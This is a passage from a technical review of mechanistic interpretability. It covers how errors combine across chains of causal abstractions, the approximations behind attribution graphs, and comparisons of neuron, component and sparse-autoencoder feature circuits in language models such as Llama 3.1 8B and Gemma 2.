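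In the network $y = n_1 n_2 n_3$, the feature model could define $G = n_1 n_2$ and compute $Y = G\,n_3$. The circuit could then merge $G$ and $n_3$ into $K = G\,n_3$, with $Y = K$. Both steps are exact, so the circuit gives the correct output for every setting of the three neurons.

But each step drops the interventions that have no counterpart at the next level, so a chain can miss experiments that a direct comparison would cover. For example, setting $n_1$ to 1 and $n_3$ to 0 forces the output to 0, which matches $K = 0$. The chained check skips this experiment because nothing in the feature model corresponds to setting $n_1$ alone to 1.

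### How two small errors can hide a large one

Explanations of language models are never exact, and approximate steps are harder to combine. Rischel and Weichwald show this with a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. Each has settings from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. If both are at 100, the probability of temperature $n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$. If only the first is at 100, it is proportional to $1/n^3$. If the first is at any other setting, it is proportional to $1/100^n$.

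Suppose someone simplifies this model by removing the influence of the second air conditioner, and then simplifies it again by removing the influence of the first. The three models make these predictions when an experimenter sets both air conditioners to 100:

| Model | What affects the temperature | Chance of a temperature above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Both air conditioners | 39% |
| After one simplification | The first air conditioner | 17% |
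| After two simplifications | Neither | 1% |

(Rischel and Weichwald give the last figure as 0.01%, but their formulas imply about 1.2%.)

They measure the error of each step with the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P$ is the more detailed model's prediction and $Q$ the simpler one's. The divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second, which sum to 0.61. But the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the gap has no limit: both steps can have divergences as small as one likes while the overall divergence is as large as one likes.

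This happens because the KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the more detailed model. The final model is badly wrong about high temperatures. The intermediate model rarely predicts them, so the divergence for the second simplification is small, but the original model predicts them often, so the divergence between the original and final models is much larger. A feature model could make a circuit's mistakes look small in the same way, if it gives too little probability to the answers that the circuit gets wrong.

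Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen-Shannon distance. If a fair coin decides which of two models produces an outcome, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the amount of information the outcome gives about which model produced it. The distance is the square root of the divergence. Their error for a step is the largest distance over all interventions. It is 0.20 for the first simplification, 0.22 for the second and 0.37 for both together. The combined error is guaranteed to be no more than the sum of the first two, 0.42.

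Other distances give the same guarantee if they meet two conditions. First, they must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one prediction to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Squared error fails this condition because two errors of 1 logit can combine into an error of 2 logits, and $2^2$ is more than $1^2 + 1^2$. Second, translating two results to a coarser level must not move them further apart. If the translation can stretch differences by a factor of up to $L$, the neuron-to-feature error has to be multiplied by $L$ before it is added to the circuit's error. This matters for activations, because a small mistake in a feature's value can become a large mistake in a later quantity.

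### The additive bound for average errors

Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for their Causal Abstraction Error, which uses the average over interventions instead of the largest error:

$$\mathrm{CAE}_{AC} \le \mathrm{CAE}_{AB} + \mathrm{CAE}_{BC}$$

The bound holds for errors measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. For a single intervention, let $P$ be the circuit's prediction, $Q$ the feature model's result in the circuit's terms, and $R$ the neurons' result in the same terms. The distance from $P$ to $R$ is at most the distance from $P$ to $Q$ plus the distance from $Q$ to $R$. The first term is the circuit's error relative to the features. The second is at most the features' error relative to the neurons, because summarising two results in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. Averaging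 over interventions gives the bound.

A chain of two steps can therefore be unacceptable even if each step is acceptable. If each just meets the benchmark's cut-off of 0.10, the total could be 0.20, which would be invalid under the benchmark.

The same argument, rearranged, shows that the total error is at least $\mathrm{CAE}_{BC} - \mathrm{CAE}_{AB}$. If the circuit has an error of 0.30 relative to the features, and the features have an error of 0.05 relative to the neurons, the circuit's error relative to the neurons is between 0.25 and 0.35. A bad circuit over good features is therefore a bad explanation of the neurons. However, a circuit may still explain the neurons well even if the features it is built on don't. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives an example in which the second step exactly undoes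 the mistake of the first, so the overall error is 0. Finding such a case requires comparing the circuit directly with the neurons.

The bound on the average also assumes that translating the interventions from one test gives the mix of interventions that the next test uses. This assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the circuit is the earlier model $Y = G$, which is wrong only when $G$ is 1 and $n_3$ is 0, and the features match the neurons exactly, so their error is 0. One team tests the circuit against the features by choosing neuron values at random and translating them, which rarely makes $G$ equal to 1, and reports an error of 1/8. Adding the two errors gives a bound of 1/8 on the circuit's error relative to the neurons. But a team that tests the circuit directly against the neurons, choosing $G$ and $n_3$ uniformly, would find an error of 1/4.

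Méloux and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding this problem, which is to choose interventions uniformly at every level and use maps in which every coarse value corresponds to the same number of fine values. The map to $G$ doesn't meet this condition, because three pairs of neuron values give $G = 0$ and only one gives $G = 1$.

For the KL divergence, Méloux and colleagues prove only a weaker bound. It has an extra term that grows with the square root of the circuit's error relative to the features, and it requires a limit on the ratio between the probabilities in $Q$ and $R$. If that ratio is never more than about 7.4 in either direction, a circuit error of 0.01 allows an extra term of up to 0.28. Small KL divergences at each step are therefore weak evidence that the whole chain is accurate.

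### Checking a circuit one link at a time

Checks can also be chained within a single level, along a circuit from cause to effect. Researchers might check that a feature controls a head as the proposed circuit describes, then check that the head controls the output, and conclude that they understand the whole path. Zennaro and colleagues prove that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if both checks find no error.

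A simplified version of subject-verb agreement shows why. Let $s$ be $-1$ for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, with both equally common. One head copies the number, so $h = s$. A second head also carries it, and the preference for a plural verb is

$$v = 2h + s$$

Suppose a circuit includes only the path $s \to h \to v$ and treats the second head's contribution as random noise of $+1$ or $-1$:

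| The experimenter sets | Network | Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s = 1$, and measures $h$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h = 1$, and measures $v$ | 1 or 3, equally often | 1 or 3, equally often |
| $s = 1$, and measures $v$ | Always 3 | 1 or 3, equally often |

The circuit passes the checks on both links but fails the check on the whole path. When the experimenter sets the first head, the second head still varies with the prompt and looks like noise, whereas changing the subject changes both heads together.

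Zennaro and colleagues prove a related result for joint interventions, that a model can be right whenever an experimenter sets either of two variables alone but wrong when the experimenter sets both. A full test therefore has to cover every combination of variables to set and variables to measure. The number of combinations grows roughly as $4^n$ for $n$ coarse variables, reaching about a million for ten. Testing each variable only against its direct causes needs about one test per variable but would miss the second head here.

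Méloux and colleagues say that the error measures in this paper, unlike their own, fail to preserve compositionality. That criticism applies to links within one pair of models, but for chains of levels, Zennaro and colleagues prove the same triangle inequality as Rischel and Weichwald.

Researchers could also apply a stricter test to each link. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a form of abstraction in which every mechanism of the coarse model has to match its own part of the fine model. The link from $h$ to $v$ would fail that test, because no part of the network computes $v$ from $h$ and independent noise.

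### The steps behind an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, involve a longer chain of approximations. An attribution graph shows how features contributed to a language model's output on one prompt. Researchers build it in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards. Using these features in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model.
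2. For the chosen prompt, they fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their original values, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as constant error terms. The effects of features on one another are then linear, and these effects become the edges of the graph.
3. They prune the features and edges that have little influence on the output.
4. They group features that seem to play the same role.

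Each step can introduce its own error:

| Step | Source of error | A way to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the MLP blocks | The features miss part of the computation or reach the same output differently | Compare the two models' next-token probabilities, with and without interventions |
| Fixing attention and error terms | These values might change if a feature changed | Change a feature in the original model and compare the result with the prediction |
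| Pruning | Many small influences can add up to a large one | Ablate all the pruned features together |
| Grouping | Features in one group can have different effects | Produce the same group value with different features and compare the outputs |

The second step is misleading because the error terms make the output exactly right on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph partly by how much of the influence on the output passes through features instead of error terms. This helps show how much the features explain, but only for the unchanged prompt. They also change features in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph, which is closer to a test of causal consistency.

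Grouping features makes interventions ambiguous. Rischel and Weichwald describe this problem using total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipoprotein. A diet that raises one kind may have different effects from a diet that raises the other, even if total cholesterol rises equally. They solve it by specifying how likely each fine-level version of a coarse intervention is. For a group of features, researchers would have to say whether "increase the group" means scaling all its features equally or, for example, increasing only the most active one.

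Grouping can also reduce the measured error by making the explanation less informative. In one of Zennaro and colleagues' examples, a model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385 relative to a more detailed model, while a model with only one possible state has an error of 0. They therefore propose a second measure, which translates the coarse model's result back to the fine level and compares it with the fine model's own result. A group labelled "grammar" might predict the output well and still do badly on this measure, because its value gives little information about which of its features are active.

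Researchers can't add a reconstruction error to a share of influence, so the additive bound requires one distance measure and compatible interventions for all four steps. They could apply the same feature changes to the original model and to each successive simplification, then measure the total variation distance between next-token probabilities before and after each step. If the average distances were 0.06, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, the final graph would be at most 0.18 from the original model on average. The same runs would also give the actual distance between the two, so the separate errors would mainly show which step to improve.

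The bound saves experiments when many graphs use the same replacement model, because researchers can measure the model's average error once. But if that average covers a wide range of prompts, the error could be much larger on the prompt someone wants to explain.

### Levels that overlap without nesting

Some explanations don't form a chain at all. Suppose one team groups four neurons by the block they belong to and another groups them by their role:

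$$b_1 = \tfrac{n_1 + n_2}{\sqrt2} \quad b_2 = \tfrac{n_3 + n_4}{\sqrt2} \qquad\qquad r_1 = \tfrac{n_1 + n_3}{\sqrt2} \quad r_2 = \tfrac{n_2 + n_4}{\sqrt2}$$

Nobody can calculate the roles from the blocks, or vice versa. But both descriptions summarise the same neurons, so some quantities must match. In particular, $b_1 + b_2$ always equals $r_1 + r_2$. If one team's model implies that this total has a variance of 4 and the other's implies a variance of 9 on the same inputs, at least one model is wrong.

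*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) offers a general way to represent such cases. Each causal model is a point in a network, and a line connects two models when one is an abstraction of the other. Each line has one map for summarising the finer model and another for translating the coarser model back. The method uses sheaf theory, which studies when local pieces of information fit together into a consistent whole. In the example, the neuron model would have a line to each of the other two models, but those two would have no line between them.

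Perfect agreement in this framework requires that translating each coarse model back reproduce the finer model's distribution exactly. Translating the blocks back makes $n_1$ equal to $n_2$ and $n_3$ equal to $n_4$, while translating the roles back makes $n_1$ equal to $n_3$ and $n_2$ equal to $n_4$. Both can be right only if all four neurons always have the same value. Real neurons vary in many more ways than a short explanation can describe, so perfect agreement is an unrealistic goal for circuits.

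A looser measure seems more useful. In *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026) define one as a sum over the lines. For each line, they summarise the finer model and calculate the KL divergence between the coarser model and that summary. This lets the neurons vary in ways that the blocks and roles ignore. The total is a score for the whole network of models, and the air-conditioner example is a reason not to treat it as a bound on the error between two distant models.

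The framework has serious limitations for comparing neurons with features. Its linear abstractions require each fine variable to belong to exactly one coarse variable, and they require at least as many fine variables as coarse ones. Learned features usually meet neither condition. The framework is better suited to circuits that group the same neurons in different ways.

The other limitation is that the maps come from the distributions of the variables, without interventions. For example, D'Acunto and colleagues quickly rule out some pairs of Gaussian models by comparing their variances along their main directions. If these variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the finer model, a coarser model with two variables must have one variance between 1 and 3 and the other between 2 and 4. Researchers would still have to intervene on the network to test any map they found.

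So far, the evidence that the methods work comes from artificial data and finance, not from the activations of a language model. In the main synthetic tests, D'Acunto and colleagues reduced 12 variables to 2, 4 or 6, using Gaussian distributions and mixtures of them, and told the algorithm which fine variables belonged to which coarse one. The learned maps matched the distributions well in every setting, but were further from the true maps when the reduction was to only 2 variables, because many different maps then fit about equally well. For the financial test, the researchers built a trading system with five agents from real industry-portfolio returns at two levels of aggregation. Their method recovered the connections between the agents with high precision.

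## Comparing neuron and feature explanations of the same behaviour

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared circuits over neurons with circuits over features on one task. They found that neuron circuits had looked much larger in earlier work because of two choices in how researchers measured neurons. That difference in size had seemed to confirm that neurons were the wrong unit.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

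Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on sentences that followed four templates. In one, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have". In another, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does". They paired each sentence with one in which the verb's subject was plural instead of singular, or singular instead of plural. For each template, they scored the units on 300 pairs, built circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring units, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. The features came from public sparse autoencoders.

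Earlier comparisons treated each coordinate of an MLP block's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations before the down-projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller under the same scoring method, integrated gradients.

The number of units in a circuit can depend heavily on where in the MLP block they are read. An MLP block in this model writes a vector with 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a single neuron determines the verb, and its effect is spread evenly over all of them. A circuit over hidden activations needs only that neuron, while a circuit over output coordinates needs all 4,096 to capture the full effect and captures only 1% of it with 41. Reading the output coordinates would therefore make a behaviour that involves one neuron seem to involve thousands of units.

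The choice between output coordinates and hidden activations also affects where the behaviour seems to happen. The highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden activations were spread more evenly through the model.

Even with the hidden activations, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by scoring the units with RelP, the gradient method that conserves the total score from layer to layer. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of those in the model, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the results only slightly for features of MLP outputs and not at all for features of the residual stream.

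The scoring method decides which units enter the circuit, although the final test always uses the original model. If 200 neurons are enough but a noisy method ranks one essential neuron in 2,000th place, the circuit will need 2,000 neurons to include it. The size of a published circuit is therefore an upper limit on how many units the behaviour requires, and we can't tell from two such limits whether neurons or features give the sparser explanation.

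The result seems fairly robust for this task. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues scored them without the partner sentences, and they came close to features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. But an explanation with few neurons may still be hard to read. When the researchers also selected connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness. The circuits also leave out the attention heads.

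The neurons' roles resemble those in the earlier accounts of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models. Neurons in the middle layers respond to the subject's number, both at the subject and at the preposition after it, and neurons in very late layers encode the verb form. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. This resemblance is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons and features are causally consistent, and similar steps and equally faithful circuits don't establish that they are.

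### Cities, states and capitals

Arora and colleagues also used neurons to repeat a result that Lindsey and colleagues first obtained with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. When a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it seems to work out "Texas" first and then "Austin". Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups as the features: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label for every group except "state", which left the top answer unchanged. For example, suppressing the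 "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across all the questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

The interventions are good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B takes the intermediate step and that the step can be found in its neurons. They are weaker evidence that neuron and feature explanations agree in general, because the two studies used different models and the researchers already knew the six groups when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. The evidence for agreement would be stronger if someone who hadn't seen the feature explanation sorted the neurons into the same groups.

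### Features that split or absorb one another

Neuron and feature explanations may disagree because of how the dictionary, the full set of features in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, was trained.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

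Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the same model, a feature in layer 3 seems to detect words that start with S, but it stays inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word is active instead. Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature and found that it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature beforehand, so the narrow feature had taken over the broad feature's role for this word.

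The three-neuron network $y = n_1 n_2 n_3$ shows how absorption can create a false conflict with a neuron explanation. Suppose $n_2$ is active only when $n_1$ is, as "short" only occurs with "starts with S". A sparse autoencoder could describe the activation $(1, 1)$ of these two neurons in either of two ways:

$$(1, 1) = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0, 1) \qquad\qquad (1, 1) = \sqrt2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1)$$

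Both are exact, but the feature activations total 2 on the left and only about 1.41 on the right. The penalty on feature activations therefore favours a dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. When all three neurons are 1, ablating $n_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablating the feature $(1, 0)$ changes nothing, because it is inactive on this input. Anyone who equated that feature with $n_1$ would think the two explanations disagree about its importance. The error term is zero throughout, so checking the reconstruction would not reveal this mistake.

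Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation with four concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another. Absorption also appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it only counts cases in which the broad feature is inactive and a single narrow one dominates.

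### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries converge on one correct list of features. Using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some features, such as one for the phrase "make sure", reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others increased it because the smaller dictionary already contained similar features.

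Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary could have six features, with two active for a blue square, or nine features, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary because fewer features are active at once.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. It used an average of four parts per feature and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts were often meaningful, but they left 45% of the variance unexplained, so we shouldn't treat the larger features as simple sums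 of smaller ones.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best evidence on the other side. They argue that a small dictionary should recover the most common underlying features, and that larger ones should add rarer features while keeping the common ones. They tested this with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When they compared activations instead of directions, the figure was 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

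Peng and colleagues also found a feature for the prefix "a" that became less accurate as the dictionary grew and then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per input as the largest ones. Some splitting may therefore result from too strict a limit on active features. However, both of their models turn a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. The result may not carry over to the internal layers of models that generate text, where Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove absorption.

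### Which features recur across training runs

To find out how much of a dictionary comes from its training, researchers can also retrain it with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared across seeds. Small dictionaries can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary with 15 features had an average match rate of 93% over five runs.

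In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features differed between runs but occupied similar subspaces. A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests why. They placed 20 features in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space, and the autoencoders found roughly the same plane each time but divided it up differently. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so knowing that a feature lies in it tells us little about the feature.

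Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski connected stability to neurons. They trained pairs of transcoders on one MLP block of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that recurred in the other run, the features that were close copies of a neuron, and the features that were both:

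| Size of the transcoder | Recurred | Copied a neuron | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of the copies recurred at every transcoder size, compared with only about 9% of the other features in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the copies correspond stably to something in the original block. That seems slightly too strong, because just over half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder were not copies.

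They also compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the copies alone scored the same, and the remaining features scored about 0.05. So the remaining features added almost nothing to this match, and even the whole transcoder responded quite differently from the block it replaces.

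The number of features that copy neurons depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised the transcoder with the neurons' own directions instead of random ones, the share of features that read roughly the same direction as a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether features resemble neurons from two dictionaries that perform about equally well.

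Agreement between neuron and feature explanations is less informative when the features copy individual neurons. For example, earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that removing the contributions of transcoder features that copy these neurons lowered accuracy from 94% to 31%. This confirms that the computation matters, but it adds little independent evidence because the features duplicate neurons already known to be important.

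Transcoders can provide detectors for specific phrases that individual neurons rarely provide. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself in its strongest example, while the best neuron did so for almost none. But it remains unclear whether the model itself uses separate representations of these phrases.

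### Attribution graphs and small margins

Many recent sparse autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which scores every feature and keeps only the $k$ highest. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that this rule can make a small change in the model look like a large change in its features.

Suppose $k$ is 1 and two features lie along perpendicular directions. The activation is $(1.00, 0.98)$, so only the first feature is active. An intervention in an earlier layer changes the activation to $(0.97, 0.98)$. The first feature falls from 1.00 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 0.98. In terms of features, one concept has replaced another, although the activation has moved by only 0.03. The error term changes from $(0, 0.98)$ to $(0.97, 0)$, which offsets nearly all of the change in the features.

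A standard attribution graph assumes the same features stay active, so in this example it would predict a fall from 1.00 to 0.97 in the first feature and no change in the second. Li tested five pairs of public TopK autoencoders on small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer. On one pair, the graph's median error was 0.74, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li reduced this to 0.12 by adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and then choosing the top $k$ again.

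The more accurate feature predictions gave worse predictions of the model's output. On subject-verb agreement, the average error in the logit difference was 0.15 for the standard graph and 0.29 for the corrected one, compared with 0.24 for predicting no change. The swapped features implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred, and nothing cancelled the excess because Li's test held the error term fixed. Much of the change in features in this test therefore came from the dictionary's selection rule.

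The effect was much smaller for autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score. In these, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the squared change, compared with 73% to 84% in the TopK pairs.

Small margins also make graphs from different seeds look less alike. Li rewrote each feature from one run as a combination of features from another, which recovered 85% of the original graph's squared size. When Li used only the features active in the second run, the share recovered fell to 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed about three quarters of that drop.

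### Finding the source of a disagreement

When a neuron explanation and a feature explanation conflict, these findings suggest some signs to look for:

| Sign | More likely source | What to try next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature is inactive on an input that fits its label, and a narrower feature is active | Dictionary | Ablate the narrower feature, with and without the broader direction |
| The conflict disappears with another seed, size or sparsity level | Dictionary | Test the subspace that the features share |
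| The features change much more than the activation | Dictionary | Include the change in the error term |
| A neuron's label fits only its strongest activations, or only the positive ones | Neuron reading | Sample its whole range, treating positive and negative values separately |
| The neuron circuit shrinks greatly with a better scoring method or an earlier reading point | Neuron reading | Repeat the comparison with both corrected |
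| A feature recurs across seeds and predicts interventions that the labelled neurons don't | Neuron reading | Look for a combination of neurons that matches the feature |

The fourth sign is common. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as features', but their weaker activations were less coherent. One of the agreement neurons in Llama 3.1 8B takes negative values on English plural subjects and positive values on some Spanish and Portuguese verbs, so a single label for it would be misleading.

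Finding the same feature in several training runs is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the feature's label is accurate. The training penalty causes absorption, so a second run could easily absorb the same concept. A feature that copies a polysemantic neuron could also recur in every run and still have a misleading label.

The imagined transcoder for pythia-1b has no feature for the subject's number, although ten neurons seem to amplify it. Features for particular nouns could have absorbed the number signal, since a word like "teachers" is always plural. A researcher could ablate those features with and without the number direction, and then check the error term for the signal. If neither the noun features nor the error term carried it, the neuron explanation would deserve more suspicion. The researcher would then replace the ten neurons' values with those from a sentence whose subject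 has the other number. If the verb preference hardly changed, the neurons probably don't carry the subject's number.

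## Comparing circuits over components with circuits over neurons

Li and Subramani found circuits at two levels in the same models and got contrasting results. Circuits over components contained mostly the same parts on every example of a task, but also for different tasks. Circuits over neurons were much more specific to their task, but changed from one example to the next. Both findings can be true of the same model, although some of the contrast comes from how Li and Subramani built and compared the circuits.

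### How the study worked

The five models were Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, the task with Mary and John, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, answering easy science exam questions, and answering hard ones. For each task, Li and Subramani scored the units on 1,000 examples and tested ablations on 200 others. They paired each example $x$ with a corrupted version $x'$ that has a different answer.

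They scored units with two methods. The first was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It estimates the effect of patching a unit without running the model separately for each one. If $a_c$ is the activation of unit $c$, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two inputs, and $L$ is the log probability of the right answer, the score is

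$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

This is the change in the unit's activation multiplied by the average gradient at $m$ points between the two inputs. Li and Subramani used five points.

The averaging fixes a problem with using only the gradient at the original input. Suppose an output equals $\min(1, h)$, and $h$ is 2 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching $h$ lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at $h = 2$ is zero, so the simpler method gives $h$ a score of 0. With five points, $h$ takes the values 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and the gradient is 1 at the first three. The average gradient is 0.6, so the score is $-2 \times 0.6 = -1.2$, close to the true effect of −1.

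The second method was RelP, which uses a modified gradient that conserves the total score from layer to layer.

For each example $i$, the circuit $C_i$ consists of the $K$% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

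Li and Subramani measured necessity by setting the task's circuit to zero and, separately, ablating a random set of other units. Necessity is the difference between the two resulting accuracies, divided by the model's original accuracy. This measure is stricter than the necessity score for the agreement head in pythia-1b, which had no random control.

The specificity gap compares the damage from different tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the gap for task $A$ is

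$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points.

### What the circuits had in common

The main results use the top 10% of units and a threshold of 50%:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
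| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

If the units in each example's circuit were random, each unit would appear in about 10% of the circuits. Almost none would reach 50%, so reuse would be about zero at both levels. The neurons therefore recur slightly more than they would by chance, and the few that recur matter a lot for accuracy.

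Not every neuron circuit was specific to its task. Ablating the neuron circuit for the task with Mary and John left accuracy on that task unchanged, and ablating the circuits for Boolean expressions had little effect at either the component or the neuron level. The average gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points include these tasks, so the gaps for the other tasks tended to be larger.

Li and Subramani tested whether features combine the advantages of both levels, using public sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The features behaved much like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The mean specificity gap, this time measured as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons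 and −0.2% for components.

The feature circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the neuron circuits' 2,242. This is weaker evidence for features than it seems, because Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons but only the top 10% of the features whose activation differed between the two inputs. Before they applied the threshold, an example's circuit therefore had about 24,000 neurons but only about 1,100 to 3,100 features.

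### One block, eight neurons

In a small made-up model, a block can matter on every input even though no single neuron in it does. The model has seven attention heads, which never affect the answer, and one MLP block with eight neurons. Task A has four equally common kinds of question. Neuron 1 supplies the answer to the first kind, neuron 2 to the second, and so on up to neuron 4. Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for task B.

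Suppose each example's circuit is the top eighth of units, which is one component or one neuron. The block is then the whole component circuit on every example, while each neuron appears on only a quarter of one task's examples:

| Task A | Components, 50% threshold | Neurons, 50% threshold | Neurons, 25% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task circuit | The block | Empty | Neurons 1 to 4 |
| Reuse | 100% | 0% | 100% |
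| Accuracy lost after ablating A's circuit | 100 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Accuracy lost after ablating B's circuit | 100 points | 0 points | 0 points |
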